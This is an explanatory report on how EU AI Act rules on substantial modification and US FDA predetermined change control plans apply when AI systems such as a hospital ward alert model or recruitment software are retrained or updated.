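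Too much resistance is also harmful. A provider worried about automation bias might design the screen to encourage doubt. If nurses then dismissed one in ten of the ward's 40 correct alerts, four more patients a week would deteriorate without a prompt response. The Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, which lost the hiring and lending professionals money.

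## When a change requires a new conformity assessment in the EU

After the approver accepts a new version of the ward model, the software company still has to check whether its existing conformity assessment covers that version. Under the AI Act, it does unless the change is a substantial modification. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation did not change the definition of that term.

### The definition in Article 3(23)

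The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces, has three conditions:

1. Someone changes the AI system after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
3. As a result, the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements "is affected", or its intended purpose differs from the one the provider assessed.

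A fall in accuracy does not by itself meet the first condition. If the ward's patients change, the model's sensitivity may drop below the documented level even though nobody has modified it. The provider may then have to correct or withdraw the model. The system includes more than the model, though, so a new alert threshold or a repaired data feed is a change even if the model's parameters stay the same.

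The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A change can therefore affect compliance without making the predictions worse. If a candidate version identifies the same patients as the old one but stops logging its alerts, the provider may no longer meet the logging requirement.

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video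 recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification.

The case is less clear if the retailer only extends the software to every job it advertises. Under Annex III's broad categories, the purpose is still recruitment. But the definition refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed", and tests on applicants for shop work are poor evidence of how well the software ranks accountants. That wording supports treating the extension as a new purpose, although Schnurr finds the case ambiguous and wants guidance on it.

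### New assessments and new providers

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will keep using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. If the ward's new version has the same alert screen as the old one, the provider could reuse its evidence about the screen, but not its evidence about accuracy.

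The burden also depends on who does the assessment. The vendor of the recruitment software can assess the new version itself, while the provider of the ward model needs a notified body and so has a stronger reason to avoid substantial modifications. Biometric systems that a notified body has certified under the Act's own procedure may not need a whole new assessment. Under Annex VII of the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the notified body examines a proposed change and may add a supplement to the certificate instead.

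Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. If the hospital's engineers retrain the ward model in a way the software company never planned, and this affects compliance, the hospital takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The software company then stops being the provider of that particular system. If it fails to give the hospital the help that the amended Article 25 requires, it can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Legal 500. The exemption for companies that forbid customers to turn a system into a high-risk one hardly fits the ward model, which is already high-risk.

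Schnurr finds no direct duty on the hospital to tell the software company about its change. The company might therefore keep including this hospital in its pooled monitoring data and search its own version for faults that the hospital's engineers introduced.

A new purpose can also make an ordinary system high-risk. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general-purpose chat system, and becomes a provider although it has not altered the chat system. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its staff a general assistant and some recruiters use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Counting such use would make many employers providers of high-risk systems by accident, but never counting it would let an employer avoid the rules by leaving the purpose unstated.

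A provider may also want to try a substantially modified version on a few patients before assessing it. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests with a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and participants' informed consent. The 2026 amendment opened this route to products such as medical devices. A limited release on one ward would probably have to follow Article 60. Shadow deployment is a borderline case, because the new version runs on live patients but nobody acts on its output.

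### Whether an improvement counts

The idea of a substantial modification comes from the EU's general product rules. As Schnurr summarises the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new if three conditions all hold: its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone makes the product available or puts it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance as long as they do not affect compliance.

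Increased risk is not part of the AI Act's definition, so it is debatable whether a change that only improves a system can "affect" its compliance. An example would be a new version of the ward model that raises sensitivity from 80% to 84% and does at least as well as the old one for every group of patients.

The word "affected" can mean a change for better or worse, and the documented sensitivity of 80% is now wrong. Schnurr's proposed criteria include any change that significantly affects performance, without requiring that performance get worse. However, complying means meeting the requirements, and the model met them both before and after the change. Recital 128 of the Act also states that it follows the established notion from product law, which depends on whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. And if a new accuracy figure were enough, nearly every unplanned retraining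 would count as a substantial modification, because two versions rarely score exactly the same.

The better reading leaves out pure improvements, but it will help providers less than they might hope. The candidate in the earlier comparison also raised sensitivity to 84%, yet it missed 25 patients whom the old version caught. If most of those patients have kidney disease, the new version creates a risk that the first assessment did not cover. To show that a change is an improvement in every respect, the provider has to do much of the testing that a new assessment would require.

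Schnurr recommends two existing guides as models for deciding when a change requires a new assessment. The one for medical devices has a flowchart and lists of significant and non-significant software changes, but it covers only which changes end the transitional rights of devices with certificates under the EU's older device laws. The other is draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Its test is whether an update creates new risks or makes known ones more likely or more serious.

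Asking how a change affects risk works better for retraining than a fixed list of changes that do or do not require a new assessment. Retraining does not fit either category, because the same procedure, run with the same code, can produce a harmless version in March and a harmful one in April. An engineer can, however, check whether the April version misses a kind of patient that the assessed version caught.

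### Changes planned in the first assessment

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Under point 2(f) of Annex IV, the description should include a detailed account of the planned changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

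Lawyers can argue over whether this covers a model that the provider retrains offline every month. Recital 128 describes the systems in question as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and Schnurr's example is online learning from user interactions or feedback. A model that engineers refit on a test server and a person then approves does not adapt automatically. However, excluding such models would favour the riskier design, because a provider could rely on a plan for a model that changes during use with no release gate, but not for one that somebody tests before each release.

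The provider may not need to win this argument, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, for any kind of system. Article 43(4) would still have a use, since nobody can foresee exactly what a system will learn during use, and the exception makes clear that such a change can still count as planned. Offline retraining under a documented plan should therefore not require a new assessment on either reading. However, a provider that relies on Article 43(4) can hardly deny that its model "continues to learn" when an authority asks about feedback loops under Article 15(4).

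### How wide a plan may be

Schnurr describes the scope of the plan as a strategic choice, because a broad plan lets the provider avoid later assessments. The Act sets no explicit limit on that scope, but Article 43(4) requires the provider to determine both the changes and the resulting performance in advance. A plan that lets the provider "retrain the model when necessary" specifies neither the changes nor the resulting performance.

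An assessor can judge a plan by working out the worst version it would allow. The provider could release that version without a new assessment, so accepting the plan in effect means accepting that version. If the ward's plan required a sensitivity of only 60%, it would allow a model that misses 20 deteriorating patients a week, and the assessor should ask whether such a model would have passed an assessment on its own. Even a minimum of 77% would allow a model that catches 33 of the 40 deteriorating patients without kidney disease but, on average, only 5.5 of the ten with it. The plan therefore needs separate minimums for groups known to be at risk, as well as a limit on false alarms.

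The plan should also state what may change. An assessor can examine a narrow permission, such as refitting the same formula on newer records from the same kind of ward. Adding a new drug as an input goes further, because the model then depends on prescription data whose quality nobody has checked. If the plan allows "new inputs as appropriate", the assessor has no evidence about those inputs to examine.

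A plan can also be too narrow to be useful. If it allows retraining only while the patients resemble those in the original records, the provider needs a new assessment just when drift makes retraining necessary. Predetermined change control plans in the US require the same balance.

### Four disputed changes

Schnurr also considers several smaller changes at the retailer. In one, the human resources department periodically retrains the recruitment model on the latest twelve months of applications. This may shift the model's performance between demographic groups, even though it looks like maintenance because the purpose and the kind of data stay the same. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply. Before retraining, the model shortlists 30% of the men and 28% of the women; afterwards, it shortlists 32% and 24%. The overall share of applicants shortlisted falls only from 29% to 28%, but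 the gap between men and women grows from two percentage points to eight.

If the vendor's initial assessment provided for yearly retraining and limited the gap to, say, three points, this version falls outside the plan and the case for a new assessment is strong. A version with a two-point gap would be a planned change. If the assessment did not mention retraining, the retailer is in a worse position than the vendor would be, because the retailer made the change and may have become the provider.

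In the next case, the department uses the vendor's settings screen to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The lower cut-off rejects fewer people, but the new weights can reorder the applicants as much as retraining can, even though no code or training data has changed. The vendor offered these settings but may not have assessed them. If the cut-off can be set anywhere from 0 to 100 but the vendor tested only 60 to 80, a cut-off of 40 is arguably unforeseen.

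The vendor can solve this for the cut-off by limiting the control to the range it has tested. Weights are more difficult because five weights with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations. The vendor would have to test a sample of these and restrict how far each weight can move.

In the third change, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. Of the four cases, this one looks most like a substantial modification. The earlier tests for bias and robustness were run on the old model, and the exception for systems that continue to learn does not apply, because the change did not come from learning. The main counterargument is that the purpose is unchanged and the initial assessment could have planned for replacements by setting tests that every new model must pass. That is plausible if the model only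 extracts job titles from CVs, since a fixed set of test CVs would reveal most errors. It is much less convincing if the model ranks the applicants itself.

Sometimes the supplier of the underlying model changes it, and the vendor may not notice. Under a literal reading of Article 25, the supplier could then become the provider of the recruitment software, because any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. This would be strange, since the supplier may know little about what its customers have built. The vendor can avoid this problem by agreeing with the supplier on a fixed model version and advance notice of any replacement.

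In the last case, a hospital has linked four systems from different vendors. System A rates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that rating when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C warns of deterioration on the ward, and sets a looser alert threshold for patients A rates low-risk. System D helps allocate beds, based partly on C's output. A's provider now recalibrates its model on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy for the elderly. A's change plan covers the update.

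The update may still harm patients. Suppose that each week it moves 100 of the ward's patients from the high-risk to the low-risk class, and six of them deteriorate. If C would have caught five of the six with the tight threshold but catches only three with the loose one, it misses two more patients a week, even though C itself is unchanged.

Taken separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification, since A's provider planned its change and C has not changed. One could instead treat the linked systems as a single system that has changed. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. But the draft concerns which systems are high-risk, not when a change is substantial. It is also unclear who would be the provider of the combined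 system. The hospital connected the two, but making it the provider would attach heavy legal duties to ordinary IT work.

The definition therefore probably doesn't cover this case, so monitoring is needed to detect it. C's provider can state in its instructions which version of A it tested C with. The hospital can then run C on recent records with the new ratings before accepting A's update.

### Small updates and the identity of a system

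The definition refers to "a change", which suggests judging each update separately. But it also refers to the initial assessment, which suggests comparing the current version with the one the provider assessed. The second reading is better, because under the first a provider could split a large change, such as the ward model's ten-point fall in sensitivity over five updates, into steps that each look minor.

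The text does not settle the point, and Schnurr suggests, as a backstop, a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. He also recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the regime. Companies that update their products often would benefit from that rule, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared. The rule is still reasonable if it comes with the periodic check, because without the check it would allow a model to decline gradually.

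Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, connects the legal question to the old philosophical question of when an object that changes piece by piece stops being the same object. On his account, an AI system stays the same if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same level of success in meeting them. He applies this to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's data engineers also make their own changes. The provider insists the system is still the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

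Under Ferrario's criterion, the new constraints and explanations change the requirements, so the old system no longer exists unless the provider planned for these changes. This criterion is stricter than the Act, which requires a new conformity assessment for an unplanned change only if it also affects compliance or the intended purpose.

The criterion is also hard to apply to performance. A retrained model rarely performs exactly as well as before, so some tolerance is necessary, but tolerance brings back the problem of small steps. If versions within two percentage points of sensitivity count as the same system, then a version with 78% sensitivity is the same system as both an 80% version and a 76% version, yet those two are different systems from each other. Comparing every version with the assessed one avoids this contradiction.

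Ferrario's practical recommendations are easier to adopt. He wants providers to describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test, and to report performance and other requirements in a standard form that allows comparison over time. The provider and the clinicians in his example would then have the same figures to refer to, though they might still disagree.

### Permitted changes that users need to know about

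A change that does not require a new conformity assessment can still affect how people should use the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what happens when expert users cannot tell why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. The two versions of the ward's model differed by only four points in sensitivity, but they disagreed about 70 of the 500 deteriorating patients. A nurse who spent a year learning which patients the old version tended to miss may now be watching the wrong ones.

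Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosing changes to users, with different information for different people. Notices about every change would overload users, but without any notice they would keep relying on outdated experience. Stopping all updates would avoid this problem but let the model drift. Under their proposal, the ward's nurses might get a two-sentence notice whenever a new version changes the result for more than 5% of any patient group, while the hospital's investigator gets the full comparison.

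They also point out that available information can still fail to reach the user, as when a clinician has access to the update notes but no time to read them during acute care. The proposal is conceptual, and someone would have to test whether nurses who read such a notice change what they do. But it addresses a real gap, because a provider could comply with the rules on substantial modification and still surprise the people who rely on its model.

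### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems already on the market lose their exemption after a significant change in design. But a recital of the 2026 amendment makes the exemption last only as long as the design "remains unchanged", so it is unclear whether minor changes also end it. Recital 177 of the original Act helps somewhat by treating a significant change as "equivalent in substance" to a substantial modification. If routine retraining would not require a new assessment of an assessed system, it should therefore not end an older system's exemption.

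The comparison is imperfect, because a substantial modification is one that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee, and an older system has never had an assessment under the AI Act. The ward model has one under device law, and its file may describe planned retraining. The recruitment software may never have been assessed. A strict authority could conclude that no changes were foreseen, so any change affecting compliance ends the exemption. A more lenient one could accept the vendor's own dated records in place of an assessment. Providers would be wise to record each system's design, performance and retraining procedure before the new rules apply to it, so that later versions can be compared with that record.

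The amendment does not define the "type and model" that the exemption covers. Ferrario had already argued that the Act lacks a test of its own for when two copies in use at the same time are the same system. The provider in his example has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If it retrained the model separately on each institution's patients, it would soon have twelve formulas under one product name. The amendment does not settle whether a significant change to one would end the exemption for the other eleven.

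### The missing guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a wide range of practical issues during the year. The Commission appears not to have published a draft on substantial modification by early December. The draft guidelines that Legal 500 discussed in November concern only classification.

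Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should combine general criteria with examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and should be written for engineers as much as for lawyers. He also lists the levels at which a change can affect compliance: the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the organisation. The organisational level includes changes to human oversight and to responsibility for monitoring. If the Commission adopts this list, a provider that replaces its human approver with automatic release might be making a substantial modification without changing the model, at least if its first assessment relied on that approval as an oversight measure.

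## Changes authorised in advance: the US approach to medical devices

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes changes that a manufacturer intends to make to a device later. The FDA can authorise the plan together with the device, so the manufacturer need not apply again for each change. The FDA proposed such plans in 2019 and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That legal basis, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers devices with and without AI. One condition is that the device must be safe and effective without any of the changes, according to *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a presentation for the FDA. A manufacturer therefore can't launch a device that needs retraining to meet that standard.

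The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects. The FDA issued the current edition in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that complies with the law.

### What a plan contains

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application, mostly those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers record smaller changes in their own files.

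The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each, the manufacturer states whether software or a person will carry it out, whether every customer will get the same version, and how often it expects to make the change. The device must keep its intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that analyses skin lesions plans to support more smartphones. It can add any phone whose camera meets the specification in the plan, but it must apply to the FDA again to use heat-sensing cameras or to offer the software directly to patients.

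The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change.

| Part of the protocol | What the manufacturer should specify | An example from the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new records, and keep test data away from the developers | Whether the labelling doctor can see the alerts |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | Whether the engineer may add a new drug as an input |
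| Performance evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and pass marks | How much sensitivity a new version may lose |
| Update procedures | How it will install the version, inform users and monitor the results | What nurses learn before the change |

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which limits how much performance can be lost over a series of updates. It also suggests asking whether mistakes in the labels are independent of the model's mistakes. On the ward they may not be, because a doctor who sees a false alert may label the patient as deteriorating.

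The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Suppose the ward model produces 120 alerts a week, and that refitting it and supporting a new laboratory analyser would each add 20. Nurses might cope with 140 alerts after either change but not with 160 after both.

### When a change falls outside the plan

Before releasing a new version, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the team followed the protocol. If both are true, it records the change and can release the version. If the plan doesn't list the change, the manufacturer applies the ordinary rules to determine whether the change needs a new application.

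If a manufacturer makes a change listed in the plan but departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new application. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the retraining, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new application even if the results are good.

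Releasing a significant change outside the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer does not have to make a planned change. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

If a candidate fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the candidate. But the FDA allows a retest if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. This is reasonable when, for example, someone loaded a damaged test file, but a team under pressure could also use it to keep testing until something passes. If a version that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. The independent validator should therefore approve the explanation for the failure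 before anyone repeats the test.

### Fewer false alarms within a margin

The FDA's patient-monitoring example closely resembles the ward model. Software in intensive care analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms significantly. The retrained software may be less sensitive than the original device, but by no more than a set margin.

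The FDA uses letters in place of figures, but the ward's figures can illustrate the method. Suppose the original model has a sensitivity of 80% and the margin is three percentage points. On the assumptions used earlier to compare two versions, the team needs records of about 960 deteriorating patients to rule out a loss that large, and a single hospital would take 19 weeks to collect them. The margin is stricter in practice than it looks, because the test has to allow for chance. A candidate that really loses two points, which is within the margin, would pass only about one time in five.

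Suppose a candidate passes and raises 60 false alerts a week instead of 80. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases the candidate without a new application. By accepting the margin, the FDA has agreed that fewer false alerts may be worth up to 1.5 more missed patients a week. It made that value judgement before anyone had trained the candidate, so the choice of margin deserves at least as much human attention as the release.

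In a second version of the example, the retrained software has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to claim this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

The example doesn't make clear whether an update should be compared with the original device's current performance or its baseline. The plan sets the margin against "the original device", but the test result refers to the original's baseline sensitivity. The two could differ greatly if the ward has changed. If the original now catches only 70% of deteriorating patients, a candidate that catches 72% is better than the original but far below the baseline of 80%. The safest approach would be to require both a comparison on today's patients and a fixed minimum sensitivity. This might block an update that would help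 somewhat, but a model that has declined so far needs a wider review than a routine update provides.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan authorised in advance. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The protocol required the updated version to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and required a check that it was not unacceptably worse than the previous version for any subgroup tested.

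### A short plan for the ward model

Suppose the software company sells the ward model to ten similar American hospitals. Its plan could allow one kind of change: refitting the same formula, with the same inputs, on newer records from adult wards. The company could do this at most once a quarter, and every hospital would get the same version. The plan would not cover new inputs, children's wards or untested alert thresholds.

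| Step | Rule | What software does | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Each quarter, or after a five-point fall in sensitivity | Opens a case | The investigator, after ruling out a faulty data feed |
| Label | Doctors read the notes without seeing scores or alerts | Rejects incomplete records | A senior doctor, for the set of labels |
| Retrain | Keep the records from before the first release in the training data | Fits the candidate | Nobody |
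| Test | Sensitivity of at least 77%, and at most three points below the original and current versions (five for kidney patients); no more than 80 false alerts per 1,000 patients | Refuses a candidate that fails | The independent validator, for the test report |
| Release | Read the notes of patients whom only the current version caught | Blocks release until the signatures are complete | The senior owner, with a written reason |
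| Install | One hospital for two weeks, then the others | Installs the version and logs its number | Each hospital's overseer, once nurses have received the notice |
| Roll back | Return to the previous version if the new one fails | Acts alone if the new version produces no scores | The on-call engineer, after a statistical alarm |

Under this plan, software can reject a candidate but cannot release one. Four weeks of pooled records from the ten hospitals would include about 2,000 deteriorating patients, enough to test both margins.

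The impact assessment would start with the worst version the plan allows, which, at 77% sensitivity, would miss 11.5 patients a week in each hospital instead of ten. The company would also have to explain how it will keep treated patients from distorting the training data, and how nurses will learn that a new version has different weak points.

The FDA doesn't require this division of work. It will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, although it suggests clear limits on what the software may change. Paulsen adds that, for automatic updates, the FDA would probably look at how the manufacturer will monitor performance and inform users. Separate quality rules require device makers to review and approve design changes, so human approval has a legal basis outside the plan.

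### Why few manufacturers use plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for plans among 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 43, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the share of plans that reported each recommended element:

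| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The study counted user notification separately, whereas the FDA treats it as part of the protocol. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and 33% used messages in the device's interface. A nurse on shift is probably more likely to see a message on the screen than a revised manual.

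Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. One barrier may have been the lack of final guidance. The FDA first issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, so the makers of many of the 794 devices had to apply without it. Use may also have risen recently, which a single figure for three years would not show.

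Another explanation is that many manufacturers do not intend to retrain their models. They may prefer to sell a frozen model and apply again every few years. A plan has little value for them, and not having one is a problem only if the model drifts.

Plans also cost money before they save any, because the manufacturer has to design tests for versions that don't exist yet. Questions about the plan could slow the review of the device. If the manufacturer and the FDA can't resolve a problem with the plan, the FDA may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Such a device would count in the study as having no plan, even though its manufacturer wanted one. The FDA's preference for narrow, specific changes probably also reduces the benefit of plans, since manufacturers can't easily predict their most valuable improvements.

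Inexperience seems a weaker explanation, because Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans. A survey of companies that considered a plan but decided against it would help distinguish between the other explanations.

The 72% figure describes only what the public can read. Manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of public summaries, and a plan may contain an impact assessment that its summary omits, so the figure does not show that the FDA authorised incomplete plans. Counting plans also does not show how many manufacturers have used them, whether the updated devices work better, or whether manufacturers followed the protocol.

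### How the US and EU rules compare

The EU exception for planned changes in Article 43(4) has the same purpose as a PCCP, but it leaves much more open.

| | US device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the plan | The FDA | The provider, or a notified body where the law requires one |
| How specific it must be | The FDA expects listed changes, each with its own tests and pass marks | Changes and performance set in advance, with no stated level of detail |
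| Who checks that the company followed it | Mainly the company, which keeps records that the FDA can inspect | Mainly the provider, subject to market authorities and any notified body |
| If the company departs from it | Probably a new application | A new assessment if the change is a substantial modification |

The biggest difference is who accepts the plan. The provider of the ward model would have to convince a notified body in Europe, much as it would the FDA in the United States. The vendor of recruitment software assesses its own product, so it can write a permissive plan and accept it too. An authority may disagree later, but by then the vendor may have released several versions.

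*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls the PCCP the most developed outside reference for the missing detail. A provider that sells in both markets could sensibly write its plan to the American standard and also use it in Europe. The provider would need to add some items, because the AI Act also covers matters such as logging and human oversight, which an American plan may barely mention.

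Neither system normally has an outsider check each version before release. When a manufacturer next applies to the FDA, it summarises the changes it has made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The validator and the senior owner are therefore often the last people who could notice that the team didn't follow the protocol. Avoiding repeated applications means giving up outside review of each version, which makes it more important that both are independent.

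US law does prevent planned changes from lowering the standard for other products. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A competitor that compares its product with the ward model must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A version whose sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 77% can become the benchmark only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

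In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator jointly published five principles for such plans. The EU did not join them. Under the principles, manufacturers should define planned changes clearly and make them verifiable. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* describes the principles as a foundation for harmonised rules.

### Why generative devices strain the method

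A change control plan works best when a manufacturer can list the changes and measure their effects. Both are difficult for a device that uses generative AI, such as a tool that reads a ward patient's notes and writes a summary for the nurse. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the FDA to anything. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

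The first difficulty is testing. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices accept open-ended inputs and can give different outputs for similar ones. Suppose a plan lets the manufacturer replace the underlying model if the new one writes 500 test summaries without a serious error. Passing that test would show with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about 0.6%. A ward with 1,000 patients a week could still get six dangerous summaries a week, or more if the test patients don't resemble the real ones. Testers also need to run the same case repeatedly. If the tool gets a case wrong one time in ten, they need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error.

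The second difficulty is controlling changes to the device's output. Prompts, safeguards and search methods can alter it, and so can a supplier's update to the underlying model. The FDA asks whether model developers should be able to give it confidential information in a "master file". Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a capsule maker telling the FDA, but not the drug company, how it makes its capsules. A master file could help the regulator judge a device, but filing would be voluntary, and the manufacturer would still need a fixed model version and notice of changes.

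The FDA is considering whether to judge generative devices somewhat as hospitals judge doctors. As Mondaq (2026) describes it, a device would first undergo tests of knowledge and safety, and then the manufacturer would confirm its performance on real or realistic cases. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. For example, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. The comparison with doctors works better for the first release than for updates, because an update may replace the model that was tested, whereas a doctor's knowledge changes little in the year after an exam.

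For that reason, the FDA is also considering repeated benchmark tests after release and reviews in which clinicians check samples of real use. In return, it might accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before release.

This exchange depends on good monitoring. Suppose one summary in 100 is dangerously wrong. A doctor who checks 24 random summaries a week needs more than 12 weeks for a 95% chance of finding one. By then the ward would have received about 125 dangerous summaries. The same checks in shadow deployment would take as long but expose no patients to the errors. Accepting more uncertainty therefore makes sense mainly when mistakes do little harm, or when the problem can appear only once staff use the device. In either case, the manufacturer should start with a small release and agree beforehand on what would end it.

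The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and the consequences of error. The Chamber warns that rules poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access to useful tools or discourage investment. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules' design, a request that fits a device that drafts a report for a radiologist better than one that acts alone.

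Lawyers disagree about how far the FDA would depart from current practice. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach would need dramatic changes to the review system and almost certainly new legislation. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the FDA still expects to apply its existing risk-based approach. A full system of credentials for devices may well need an act of Congress, but the FDA can already attach monitoring duties to some authorisations. Paulsen gives the example of Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that identifies patients at risk of sepsis. When the FDA authorised it, the agency required devices of that type to have a plan for managing performance after release.

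## How an assessor judges the design

In the EU, the assessor who judges whether the ward model's monitoring and retraining comply with the law works for a notified body or a public authority. For most Annex III systems, the first assessor works for the provider. All these assessors depend heavily on records because they are rarely present when a team retrains a model.

### Two routes

The first route is internal control, in which the provider assesses itself through three checks, which Springlex reproduces in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements. It also verifies that its development process and post-market monitoring match the documentation.

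The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the other route, in which a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The body then keeps the quality management system under surveillance while the certificate lasts.

| System | Route | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and most other Annex III uses | Internal control | The provider |
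| Biometrics | Internal control if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as the ward model | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |

For biometrics, the provider can choose between the two routes only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules adopted by the Commission, according to Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part, according to the European Commission's page on Article 43. The provider can normally choose any notified body, but for systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, a market surveillance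 authority acts as the notified body.

The ward model is assessed under device law, but the 2026 amendment added more of the AI Act's requirements to that assessment. Under the new Article 43(3), published on EUR-Lex, the notified body must also assess the quality management system that Article 17 requires, and the surveillance rules of Annex VII apply afterwards. Several other parts of Annex VII already applied to devices. They let the notified body access the training and test data where relevant, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and inspect the trained model as a last resort. Annex VII also requires the provider to retrain the model before applying again if the training data do not meet the Act's requirements.

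Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer can now use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

### What the assessor examines

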